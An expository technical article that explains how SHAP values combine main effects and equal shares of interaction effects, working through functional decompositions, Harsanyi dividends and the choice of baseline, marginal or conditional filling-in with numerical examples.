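# Why SHAP values can mislead: how they merge main effects and interaction effects

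## What a SHAP value reports, and what main and interaction effects are

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input feature a number, called its SHAP value, and these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Researchers objected in 2023 that when a model's features act jointly, a single number per feature mixes the effect a feature has by itself with the effect it has only in combination with other features.

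### A prediction and one number per feature

Any trained model is a function that takes a list of features, like a flat's floor area or a patient's age, and returns a number, such as a price, a probability or a risk score. We write this function as $f(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ lists the $d$ features of one case.

A linear model's prediction is a constant plus the sum of each feature's value times its weight, so feature $j$ moves the prediction away from the average by its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of such a simple model is the model itself. A deep neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees has no single weight for each feature. Lundberg and Lee propose explaining each prediction of these models with a second, much simpler model, which holds for that prediction only and consists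 of a constant plus one number per feature.

Christoph Molnar illustrates this in the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* with a model that predicts apartment prices. The model predicts €300,000 for a 50 m² flat on the second floor, near a park, in a building that bans cats. The average prediction over all apartments is €310,000, so the difference to explain is −€10,000. One possible explanation is that the park adds €30,000, the size adds €10,000, the floor adds nothing, and the cat ban subtracts €50,000.

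People want this kind of explanation because it is in euros, like the prediction, and leaves no remainder. It is also short. A model with ten features gets ten numbers, whereas a complete account of their effects, separately and in every combination, has 1,024 terms by Molnar's count in the chapter *Functional Decomposition*.

### Predicting with some features unknown

To credit a feature with part of a prediction, one has to know what the model would predict without it. Most models cannot take an input with gaps, so something has to fill them. The value function $v(S)$ is the rule for doing this: it gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The background data are the sample of cases from which the unknown features get their values. Interventional SHAP, for which the plain term "SHAP value" stands from here on, draws the unknown features without regard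 to the known ones (the alternative takes the known ones into account):

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

Here $x_S$ are the known values of the case, $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features, and $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ are the background cases.

Molnar works through one draw by hand to show what a cat ban adds to the prediction for a flat when the park and the area are already known. The model predicts €310,000 for the flat with its own park, area and cat ban but the floor of a donor, another apartment chosen at random. Replacing the ban with the donor's rule, which allows cats, raises the prediction to €320,000, so the ban contributes minus €10,000 in this draw. Repeating the draw with many donors and averaging the results gives a stable figure.

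Changing the background data can change how SHAP explains the same prediction. Another of Molnar's models gives a certain male penguin a probability of 0.21 of being female, against an average of 0.51 for all penguins. With all penguins as background, most of the features push the prediction towards male, but with only the penguin's own species as background, body weight becomes the reason for the low probability.

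### The Shapley formula

How much a feature changes the expected output depends on which features are already known. The cat ban took off €10,000 once the park and the area were known; with nothing else known it might take off some other amount. Shapley's way out is to average over all the possibilities. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in random order and noting how far the expected output moves when feature $k$ appears. The Shapley value of $k$ is the average of that movement over all orders:

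$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{k\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change when $k$ joins the known set $S$. The weights come from the random order. Feature $k$ is equally likely to be in each of the $d$ positions, which gives the factor $1/d$. If $k$ is in position $|S|+1$, every set of $|S|$ other features is equally likely to precede it, which gives the inverse binomial coefficient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the product of these two factors as $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$, the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $k$.

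When $S$ is empty, the bracket in the sum is the feature's standalone effect, the change from revealing it first. When $S$ contains all the other features, the bracket is the in-context effect, the change from revealing it last. Both terms have weight $1/d$. In a model with two features, these are the only terms, so the SHAP value is the mean of the standalone and in-context effects.

An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets of the features. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software either samples or uses the structure of particular models such as decision trees.

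Shapley proved that, for a given value function, only this average has four properties, which the literature calls axioms:

- Efficiency: the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features get the same value if they change the expected output equally, whatever else is known.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the expected output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, a feature's value is the sum of its values in the two. This is why one can compute SHAP values for a random forest tree by tree and then average them.

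Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of required properties. The most distinctive is consistency, which requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. Their uniqueness theorem covers explanations that consist of a constant plus one number per feature. It does not establish whether such an explanation is detailed enough for a given model.

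### Main effects and interaction effects

Whether a SHAP value is detailed enough depends on how the model combines the features. Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* uses a model that predicts house prices from two features, size and location. The table gives the model's prediction for each of the four kinds of house, with averages that assume the four kinds are equally common in the background data.

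| | Small house | Big house | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad location | 150,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Good location | 200,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Average | 175,000 | 325,000 | 250,000 |

The model predicts that a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in a bad location and 200,000 more in a good location. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of size depends on location. If the model had predicted 300,000 for the big house in the good location, size would have added 100,000 in both locations and there would be no interaction.

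Molnar splits the prediction of 400,000 by starting with 150,000 for a small house in a bad location, then adding 100,000 for size, 50,000 for location, and another 100,000 that applies only when the house is both big and in a good location. SHAP starts from the average prediction instead, so a comparable split must start there too. Such a split requires partial dependence functions, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001.

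The partial dependence function of a chosen set of features is the model's average output with those features held fixed and the rest varying over the background data. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* defines it as an expectation, the same one as the value function above. They differ only in how people use them: the value function uses the feature values of one particular case, while a partial dependence plot shows the whole curve for a feature. For size, the partial dependence function is 175,000 for small houses and 325,000 for big ones, as shown in the bottom row of the table.

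The main effect of a feature is its partial dependence minus the average prediction. Being big has a main effect of 325,000 − 250,000 = 75,000, and being in a good location has a main effect of 300,000 − 250,000 = 50,000. Adding both to the average gives 375,000. The model predicts 400,000, and the remaining 25,000 is the interaction effect of size and location. In Molnar's own split, the interaction effect was 100,000. Both figures are correct because the size of an interaction effect, like that of a main effect, depends on the starting point.

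With more than two features, there can also be interactions among three or more at a time. Each is what remains of the features' joint effect after accounting for the effects of all smaller sets of them. Molnar warns against counting every product in a model's formula as just an interaction, because a product can also contain main effects. In Molnar's example, the function is $x_1 \cdot x_2$ and both features are positive and independent. Raising $x_1$ always raises the output, so $x_1$ has a main effect.

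For the big house in the good location, the standalone effect of size is 75,000 and the in-context effect is 400,000 − 300,000 = 100,000, so the SHAP value of size is their average, 87,500. The same calculation for location gives 62,500. The two SHAP values add up to 150,000, which is the difference between the average prediction and the 400,000 predicted for this house. For a big house in a bad location, the in-context effect of size is 50,000, so its SHAP value is only 62,500, even though the main effect of being big is 75,000 in both houses.

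### Clinical use and the charge against SHAP

Interactions like this one appear in models that doctors might one day use. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of multiple machine learning models for identifying factors*, studied 1,650 stroke patients at a hospital in China and trained models to recognise those with impaired walking. SHAP ranked age and the ratio of two kinds of white blood cell, a marker of inflammation, as the most important of five features. A high ratio received clearly larger SHAP values in men than in women with comparable ratios. However, the model was weak. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.868 on the patients it was trained on and 0.681 on others, so the pattern may reflect this model more than it reflects stroke.

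A larger study has a more reliable model and the same feature of interest, the duration of the operation. Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, used the records of 35,702 patients from three Japanese hospitals to predict death, infection and other serious complications within 30 days of an operation. They ranked the predictors by mean absolute SHAP, the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many patients, and duration came first in all three types of model they trained. They also computed interactions between pairs of features for the two tree-based types. Duration was prominent there too, interacting with age, fluid balance and the blood protein albumin, among others. The effect of the top-ranked feature on the predicted risk therefore varied with the rest of the patient's record.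 Nishino and colleagues warn against reading SHAP values as causal effects. Separately, even as a description of the model alone, a SHAP value for duration combines its main effect with shares of its interactions with other features.

That is the charge against SHAP. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, report the argument that SHAP values can mislead because they "merge main and interaction effects into a single local effect". "Local" here means that the number belongs to one case and can depend on all of its features, as the value of size did in the two big houses. Partial dependence plots do not escape criticism either. Liu and colleagues object that a plot for one feature ignores interactions altogether, and they recommend estimating all the effects separately. (Anyone who checks their paper should know that the Shapley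 formula printed there lacks the factor $1/d$.)

Liu and colleagues trace the argument to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023), which shows that a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For the size of the well-placed big house, that is 75,000 plus half of 25,000, or 87,500. Both parts are positive here, so adding them does little harm. The paper also gives a two-feature function in which the parts have opposite signs and cancel, so a feature that affects the output gets a SHAP value of zero.

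## How to split a prediction into effects and recover the SHAP value from them

To take a SHAP value apart into a main effect and shares of interactions, one starts with the whole model and writes it as a sum of components:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_{k} f_k(x_k) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} f_S(x_S)$$

Such a sum is a functional decomposition. Each component $f_S$ depends only on the features in its subset $S$. The component for the empty set, $f_\emptyset$, is a constant, the components for single features are main effects, and the rest are interaction effects. There are $2^d$ components, one for each subset, though many may be zero.

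### Many splits of the same model

The equation above does not say what the components are. Take the model $f(x) = x_1 x_2$. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$x_1 x_2 = ab + b(x_1 - a) + a(x_2 - b) + (x_1 - a)(x_2 - b).$$

The right-hand side has a constant, two main effects and an interaction, and it equals the model for any $a$ and $b$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 11$, the prediction is 121. With $a = b = 0$, the interaction is 121, and the constant and main effects are zero. With $a = b = 10$, the constant is 100, each main effect is 10, and the interaction is 1.

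In a sum of single-feature functions, only constants can move between components, but once interactions are allowed, whole functions can move too. An extreme split puts the entire model into the last component, $f_{1\dots d}$, and sets all the others to zero. So the statement "this feature has a large main effect" means nothing without a rule for choosing among the splits.

### The constraint that settles the split

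Liu and colleagues take their rule from Hiabu and colleagues. For every subset $S$, the components inside $S$ have to add up to the partial dependence function of $S$:

$$\sum_{U \subseteq S} f_U(x_U) = v(S)$$

Here $v(S)$ is again the value function of interventional SHAP. With two features, the rule gives four equations:

$$\begin{aligned} f_\emptyset &= v(\emptyset) \\ f_\emptyset + f_1 &= v(\{1\}) \\ f_\emptyset + f_2 &= v(\{2\}) \\ f_\emptyset + f_1 + f_2 + f_{12} &= v(\{1,2\}) \end{aligned}$$

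Each equation introduces exactly one new unknown, so solving them from top to bottom gives a single value for each unknown. The same works for any number of features when smaller subsets come before larger ones, so exactly one decomposition satisfies the rule. The last equation ensures that the effects decompose the model's prediction, because the expected output with all features known is that prediction.

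Hiabu and colleagues call their rule the marginal identification. It requires that averaging the model over some features, without conditioning on the rest, removes every component that contains any of those features and leaves all other components unchanged. This is the same requirement as before, because fixing the features in $S$ means averaging out those in $\bar S$.

The components that averaging removes must cancel as a group. They need not average to zero one by one, and this has an odd consequence when features are correlated. Liu and colleagues consider the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean zero. Let $c$ be the average of $X_1X_2$, which is zero if the features are uncorrelated. The components are

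$$f_\emptyset = 2c, \quad f_1 = x_1 - 2c, \quad f_2 = -2c, \quad f_{12} = 2x_1x_2 + 2c.$$

Feature 2 has a main effect of $-2c$ whatever its value, even though $x_2$ never appears alone in the formula. When both features are unknown, SHAP draws their values together from the background data, which preserves their correlation, and the average output is $2c$. When feature 2 is known, SHAP draws feature 1 from its own distribution, regardless of feature 2's value. This removes the correlation, so the expected output drops from $2c$ to zero, and that change is the main effect of feature 2.

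### Solving for the components

Instead of working through the equations one at a time, one can write the solution down directly by inclusion and exclusion, that is, by alternately adding and subtracting the values for smaller and smaller subsets:

$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{U \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |U|}\, v(U)$$

For a pair of features this is $f_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$. For three features it is

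$$\begin{aligned} f_{123} = {}& v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{2,3\}) \\ & + v(\{1\}) + v(\{2\}) + v(\{3\}) - v(\emptyset). \end{aligned}$$

We can check the formula by adding up the components of all subsets $T$ of a set $S$. Each $v(U)$ occurs once for every $T$ that contains $U$, with a plus sign if $T$ has an even number of features beyond those in $U$ and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Unless $U$ is $S$ itself, the features in $S$ but not in $U$ form a non-empty set, which has as many subsets of even size as of odd size, so the pluses and minuses cancel. This leaves only $v(S)$, as the constraint requires.

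This solution is called the Möbius inverse in combinatorics and the Harsanyi dividend in game theory, after the economist John Harsanyi. A group of players who work together may earn more or less than its smaller groups already account for, and the dividend is that difference. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe it as the contribution of a group that cannot be attributed to any of its subgroups.

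Each component is a single function of the features it involves. In a house-price model, for example, the interaction of size and location has the same value for any two houses with the same size and location, however much they differ in age or condition. SHAP values lack this property. Hiabu and colleagues call explanations that have it global. They also prove that the components depend only on the model's predictions and the background distribution, not on whether the model is written as, say, a single formula or a sum of several hundred trees.

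### A worked example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a model of two features and one case. The average prediction is 5. Fixing feature 1 at its value raises the expected output to 10, fixing feature 2 lowers it to 3, and the prediction with both known is 12. Then

$$f_\emptyset = 5, \quad f_1 = 10 - 5 = 5, \quad f_2 = 3 - 5 = -2, \quad f_{12} = 12 - 10 - 3 + 5 = 4.$$

Without an interaction, the prediction would be 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. The model predicts 12, so the interaction adds 4.

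Liu and colleagues stop at the components, but the SHAP values are only a short step away. Each feature keeps its main effect and takes half of the interaction:

| Known features | Partial dependence value | Component | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | | |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **SHAP value** | | | **7** | **0** |

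The Shapley formula gives the same result without any decomposition. Feature 2 changes the expected output by 3 − 5 = −2 if it is added first and by 12 − 10 = 2 if it is added last, which average 0. For feature 1, the two changes are 5 and 9, which average 7. The values 7 and 0 add up to 12 − 5, as they should.

So feature 2 gets a SHAP value of zero here, even though it has a main effect of −2 and takes part in an interaction of +4. Its half of the interaction, +2, cancels the main effect. A reader who sees only the zero may think the feature is irrelevant.

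### Why each feature gets an equal share

The halving in the example is an instance of a general formula, which Hiabu and colleagues prove by adapting a lemma from Shapley's article of 1953. Fix one case, so that every component $f_S(x_S)$ is just a number. According to the constraint, the expected output with the features in $U$ known is the sum of the components that lie inside $U$:

$$v(U) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S)\, \mathbf{1}[S \subseteq U]$$

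The symbol $\mathbf{1}[S \subseteq U]$ is 1 if all the features in $S$ are among the known ones, and 0 otherwise. The value function is therefore a sum of very simple games, one for each component. The game for $S$ pays $f_S(x_S)$ once all the members of $S$ are known, and before that it pays nothing. Shapley's axioms then do the rest:

1. By additivity, one can deal with the game of each component by itself and add up the results.
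2. In the game for $S$, a feature outside $S$ never changes the payment, so by the dummy axiom it gets zero. The game for the constant $f_\emptyset$ pays the same amount from the start, and no feature gets anything from it.
3. Take two features that both belong to $S$. Adding either one to a set that lacks both of them changes nothing, because the other is still missing. The two are interchangeable, and by symmetry they get the same amount.
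4. By efficiency, the amounts add up to the full payment $f_S(x_S)$. There are $|S|$ members with equal amounts, so each gets $f_S(x_S)/|S|$.

Adding up over the components gives the equal-share formula:

$$\phi_k(x) = \sum_{S \ni k} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|} = f_k(x_k) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + \frac{1}{d} f_{1\dots d}(x)$$

We can also derive this formula without the axioms by adding features in random order. In the game for $S$, the full value appears when the last member of $S$ is added, and all of it counts as that feature's contribution. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets the full value in $1/|S|$ of the orders. In the example, the interaction of 4 goes entirely to whichever of features 1 and 2 is added second, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature half.

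The formula also depends on having the right decomposition. Suppose someone splits the model in another way and a pair component $g_{12}$ comes out that does not satisfy the constraint. Hiabu and colleagues work out what this component adds to the SHAP value of feature 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big( g_{12}(x_1,x_2) - \mathbb{E}[g_{12}(X_1,X_2)] + \mathbb{E}[g_{12}(x_1,X_2)] - \mathbb{E}[g_{12}(X_1,x_2)] \Big)$$

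Four terms now replace the one term in the equal-share formula, and the expressions for three and four features fill most of a page. Reading the coefficients off a model's formula and halving the products therefore usually gives the wrong SHAP value.

### The formula for three features

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) derives the three-feature case directly from the Shapley formula, which shows where the fractions come from. When feature 1 joins a set of known features, the expected output changes by the sum of all components that contain feature 1 and no other features from outside that set.

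| Known before feature 1 | Weight | Change when feature 1 appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | $f_1$ |
| 2 | 1/6 | $f_1 + f_{12}$ |
| 3 | 1/6 | $f_1 + f_{13}$ |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | $f_1 + f_{12} + f_{13} + f_{123}$ |

The main effect occurs in every row, so its total weight is 1. The interaction with feature 2 occurs in the second and fourth rows, with a total weight of 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and the same goes for the interaction with feature 3. The three-way interaction occurs only in the last row, with a weight of 1/3. The three SHAP values are

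$$\begin{aligned} \phi_1 &= f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac{1}{3} f_{123} \\ \phi_2 &= f_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{12} + f_{23}) + \tfrac{1}{3} f_{123} \\ \phi_3 &= f_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{13} + f_{23}) + \tfrac{1}{3} f_{123} \end{aligned}$$

For three features, SHAP combines seven components into three values. A model that consists only of an interaction shows most clearly how much this can hide. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) use a checkerboard as an example in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. In three dimensions, the model returns 1 on the white cells and 0 on the black ones. If the cases are spread evenly over a board with an even number of cells along each side, the average output is 1/2. It is still 1/2 when one or two coordinates are known, because white and black remain equally likely. All the main effects and pair interactions are therefore zero.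 On a white cell, the three-way interaction is 1/2, so each feature gets a SHAP value of 1/6.

A model that adds 1/6 for each of three features would give the same three numbers. In that model, knowing a single feature changes the expected output, which it does not do on the checkerboard. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that one cannot tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions.

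### Whether the shares have to be equal

The equal division comes from the symmetry axiom, and it is debatable whether that axiom should apply to model features. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, study all the rules that divide each dividend among the members of its group in fixed proportions. Every such rule is efficient, but only equal proportions give the Shapley value.

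In the example, giving the whole interaction to feature 1 produces the values 9 and −2, and giving it all to feature 2 produces 5 and 2. Both pairs add up to 7, as do SHAP's values of 7 and 0. The sign of feature 2's value therefore depends on how one divides the interaction. The model doesn't determine this split, because the interaction is by definition the part of the prediction that needs both features.

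Il Idrissi and colleagues think that the axioms do little to justify Shapley values as explanations of models, and that efficiency is the only one that matters there. They treat the division as a choice that depends on the purpose. One proposal they cite, by Frye and colleagues in 2020, favours revealing features in orders that agree with what is known about causes and effects. This approach seems right, but without outside knowledge there is no reason to favour either feature. That is an argument for equal shares, and an equally good one for leaving the interaction undivided and reporting it as a third number.

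### Each value function has its own decomposition

The proof of the equal-share formula does not use the fact that $v(S)$ is a partial dependence function. Bordt and von Luxburg extend the result to value functions that meet two requirements. With all features known, the value function must return the prediction, and for any subset $S$, it may depend only on the values of the features in $S$. They call such a value function subset-compliant. The value functions of interventional SHAP, which draws the unknown features from their marginal distribution, and observational SHAP, which draws them from their distribution given the known features, are both subset-compliant.

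Three of their theorems together give a complete correspondence.

- Theorem 4 starts from a subset-compliant value function. Inclusion and exclusion turn it into a functional decomposition of the model, which they name the Shapley-GAM. (A generalized additive model, or GAM, is a sum of functions of single features, sometimes with a few low-order interactions added.)
- Theorem 6 shows that the Shapley values for that value function are equal shares of the components of the decomposition. It covers more than this, since it also gives the weights for n-Shapley values, an extension that assigns numbers to groups of up to n features.
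- Theorem 7 goes in the opposite direction. Take any functional decomposition at all, and define $v(S)$ as the sum of the components inside $S$. The result is a subset-compliant value function, and its decomposition is the one that was put in.

Choosing a value function and choosing a decomposition are therefore the same decision. This decision matters even for a simple model that Bordt and von Luxburg consider, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are normally distributed with mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$. With marginal filling-in, the main effects are $x_1$ and $x_2$ and there is no interaction. With conditional filling-in, each feature helps predict the other, so the main effects become $(1+\rho)x_1$ and $(1+\rho)x_2$. These no longer add up to the prediction, and an interaction of $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$ makes up the difference. Whether this model contains an interaction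 therefore depends partly on the value function. The SHAP value of feature 1 also changes, from $x_1$ with marginal filling-in to $(1 + \rho/2)x_1 - (\rho/2)x_2$ with conditional filling-in.

The two requirements are also quite weak. They allow the extreme split from before, now with the average prediction as the constant and the rest of the model in the last component. By Theorem 7, this split also has a value function, which stays at the average until every feature is known. The equal-share formula then gives each of $d$ features the same value, $1/d$ of the difference between the prediction and the average. This explanation is worthless, yet it satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity for that value function. The axioms constrain how to divide the values $v(S)$, but they cannot correct a badly chosen value function, as Il Idrissi and colleagues stress.

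Theorem 6 also makes precise what SHAP values leave out. SHAP condenses the $2^d - 1$ components besides the constant into $d$ numbers, so many sets of components must lead to the same SHAP values. For two features one can write them all down. For any number $t$, the components

$$f_\emptyset = 5, \quad f_1 = 7 - t, \quad f_2 = -t, \quad f_{12} = 2t$$

give a prediction of 12 and SHAP values of 7 and 0. Liu and colleagues' example is the case $t = 2$. With $t = 0$, feature 2 does nothing whatever. With $t = 7$, feature 1 has no main effect, feature 2 lowers the expected output by 7, and an interaction of 14 outweighs both.

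Bordt and von Luxburg describe this as different functions having the same Shapley values, which is true of one case at a time. Adding up the SHAP values within each possible case would recover all the model's predictions, apart from a constant. Two models whose SHAP values agree everywhere can therefore differ only by a constant, so the ambiguity mainly affects people who look at a single explanation.

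### Where the result comes from

The formula is much older than SHAP. Its building blocks, games that have a nonzero value only when every member of a certain group is present, are already in Shapley's 1953 article. Il Idrissi and colleagues credit Harsanyi's 1963 work on bargaining with both the formula for the dividends and the interpretation of the Shapley value as an equal division of them. Gian-Carlo Rota made the inversion part of a general theory in 1964. Bordt and von Luxburg, as well as Fumagalli and colleagues, trace the equal-share formula in its present form to a 1997 article by Michel Grabisch on set functions, which assign a number to every subset of a collection.

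The statistician Art Owen brought the idea to models in 2014, though for a different quantity. Owen wanted to know how much each input contributes to the variance of a model's output over all cases. If the features are independent, the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the components, and the Shapley value of an input is

$$\sum_{S \ni k} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(f_S(X_S)\big)}{|S|}.$$

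This has the same form as the SHAP formula but is much safer to interpret. Variances are never negative, so the shares cannot cancel, and an input gets zero only if all its components are constant. The components of a single prediction can have either sign, so they can cancel in a SHAP value. But Fumagalli and colleagues show that when features are dependent, Owen's version mixes covariances between the components with the variances.

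For single predictions, Bordt and von Luxburg list a 2020 technical report by T. L. Keevers as an independent rediscovery. Several groups reached much the same result in 2022. Hiabu and colleagues report that their first preprint was already online when the papers by Herren and Hahn and by Bordt and von Luxburg came out. Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, used a functional decomposition to approximate Shapley values with little computation when there are many predictions to explain.

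The papers overlap but differ in scope. Hiabu and colleagues tie the formula to partial dependence functions and thus to interventional SHAP, while Bordt and von Luxburg cover all subset-compliant value functions. Hiabu and colleagues write that this general treatment gives no explicit solutions. That is no longer true of the published version of Bordt and von Luxburg's paper, which states the inversion formula and writes it out for both common value functions. Harsanyi's dividends are numbers that belong to one game, and in SHAP every case is a new game. All of these papers added to the game theory by treating the dividends as components, so that the dividends from all the games together form functions that one can plot.

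Herren and Hahn presented the formula as a result about functional ANOVA, a decomposition that statisticians have used since the 1940s. Its classical form assumes independent features, and under that assumption every component except the constant averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the others. In an August 2026 revision, Herren, Hahn and new co-author Rafael Alcantara acknowledge that earlier versions did not clearly separate the split into Harsanyi dividends, which is always valid, from the reading of those dividends as functional ANOVA effects, which requires independence. People who use SHAP on real data, where features are nearly always correlated, can therefore rely on the equal shares, but they cannot assume that a main effect averages to zero or is unaffected by correlations in the background data.

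## Choosing what replaces an unknown feature

The sizes of a model's main effects and interactions depend on which values replace the unknown features, because each choice defines a value function with its own decomposition. Fumagalli and colleagues compare three ways of choosing those values.

### Baseline, marginal and conditional filling-in

- Baseline filling-in takes the unknown features from one fixed reference case $b$, so $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. It answers how the prediction differs from the prediction for that reference case.
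- Marginal filling-in, which interventional SHAP uses, ignores the known features when it fills in the others. It answers what the model would return on average if someone set the inputs in $S$ by hand and let the others vary as usual.
- Conditional filling-in averages over cases that resemble this one in the known features, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. It answers what prediction to expect for a case when only the features in $S$ are known.

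Suppose we know that a flat has 200 m² but not how many rooms it has. Baseline filling-in uses the number of rooms in the reference flat. Marginal filling-in draws the number from all flats, including one-room flats, while conditional filling-in draws it only from flats of about 200 m².

The choice can change even the sign of an interaction. Take the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with jointly normal features that have mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.5. At $x = (1, 1)$ the prediction is 3, and the formulas that Fumagalli and colleagues derive for this kind of model give the following components:

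| Filling-in | Constant | Main effect of each feature | Interaction | SHAP value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $b = (0, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Baseline, $b = (-1, -1)$ | −1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 |

In every row, the constant, the two main effects and the interaction add up to 3. With a reference case of (−1, −1), neither feature has a main effect, so the interaction accounts for the whole difference between the constant and 3. When unknown features are filled in conditionally, the interaction is negative, even though the product in the formula has a positive sign and both features are positive.

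Fumagalli and colleagues also prove when the choice makes no difference. If the features are independent, the known ones carry no information about the others, so marginal and conditional filling-in give the same result. If the model is linear, its average output equals its output at the feature means, so marginal filling-in gives the same result as a baseline at those means. All three methods agree if the features are independent, the baseline is at the means, and the model is linear in each feature separately. Such a model can still include products of different features.

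Outside these cases, the choice often depends on how much computation each method needs. A baseline needs one call to the model per subset of features. Sarpong and Commey list common baselines such as all zeros, the mean, or a blurred version of an image. Marginal filling-in needs many calls per subset, and conditional filling-in also needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to get with many features. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software packages use the marginal version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the variant for decision trees, also do so by default. They still offer an older "path-dependent" option that approximates conditional filling-in, sometimes badly.

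### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The simplest model that shows the difference is $f(x) = x_1$, which takes two inputs and ignores the second. Let both features be standardized and jointly normal with correlation 0.8, and take the case $x = (1, 1)$. The model predicts 1 for this case and 0 on average. Once feature 1 is known, the expected output is 1 under both marginal and conditional filling-in. The two methods differ only when feature 2 alone is known. Marginal filling-in then draws feature 1 from its whole distribution, which averages 0, while conditional filling-in draws it from cases where feature 2 equals 1, where it averages 0.8.

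| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Main effect of feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main effect of feature 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.8 |
| **SHAP value of feature 1** | **1** | **0.6** |
| **SHAP value of feature 2** | **0** | **0.4** |

Conditional filling-in gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. It also produces an interaction in a model that has none, as it did for $x_1 + x_2$. A negative interaction of this kind measures redundancy in the data. Each feature alone lets us predict much of the output, but the two provide largely the same information, so the −0.8 corrects for double counting.

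This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, which can depend on a feature the model does not use. Here, learning feature 2 changes the expected output from 0 to 0.8.

The same thing happens in larger models. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four features, one of which had no effect on the target, and fitted a model of the correct form. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional filling-in gave all four features, including the useless one, equally high standalone effects. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove a version of this result for models that predict the time until an event such as death. A feature without any direct effect has a marginal main effect of zero, but a nonzero conditional one if the feature depends on another that matters.

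SHAP can respect the data distribution without crediting unused features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, object that the usual conditional formula does not isolate pure interactions when features are dependent. They study a decomposition, going back to work by Charles Stone and Giles Hooker, in which every component must be uncorrelated with all functions of any smaller subset of its features. The interaction in the example fails this test because it equals $-0.8x_2$, a function of feature 2 alone. The only decomposition of $f(x) = x_1$ that passes assigns all of $x_1$ to feature 1, with no effect for feature 2 and no interaction. Dividing such components equally among their features gives another version of SHAP, which *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) works out for categorical features. However, Ferrere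 and colleagues' theory assumes that the probability density stays above some positive minimum across the whole range of the features. Real data often violate this because some combinations of feature values never occur.

### Predictions for cases that do not exist

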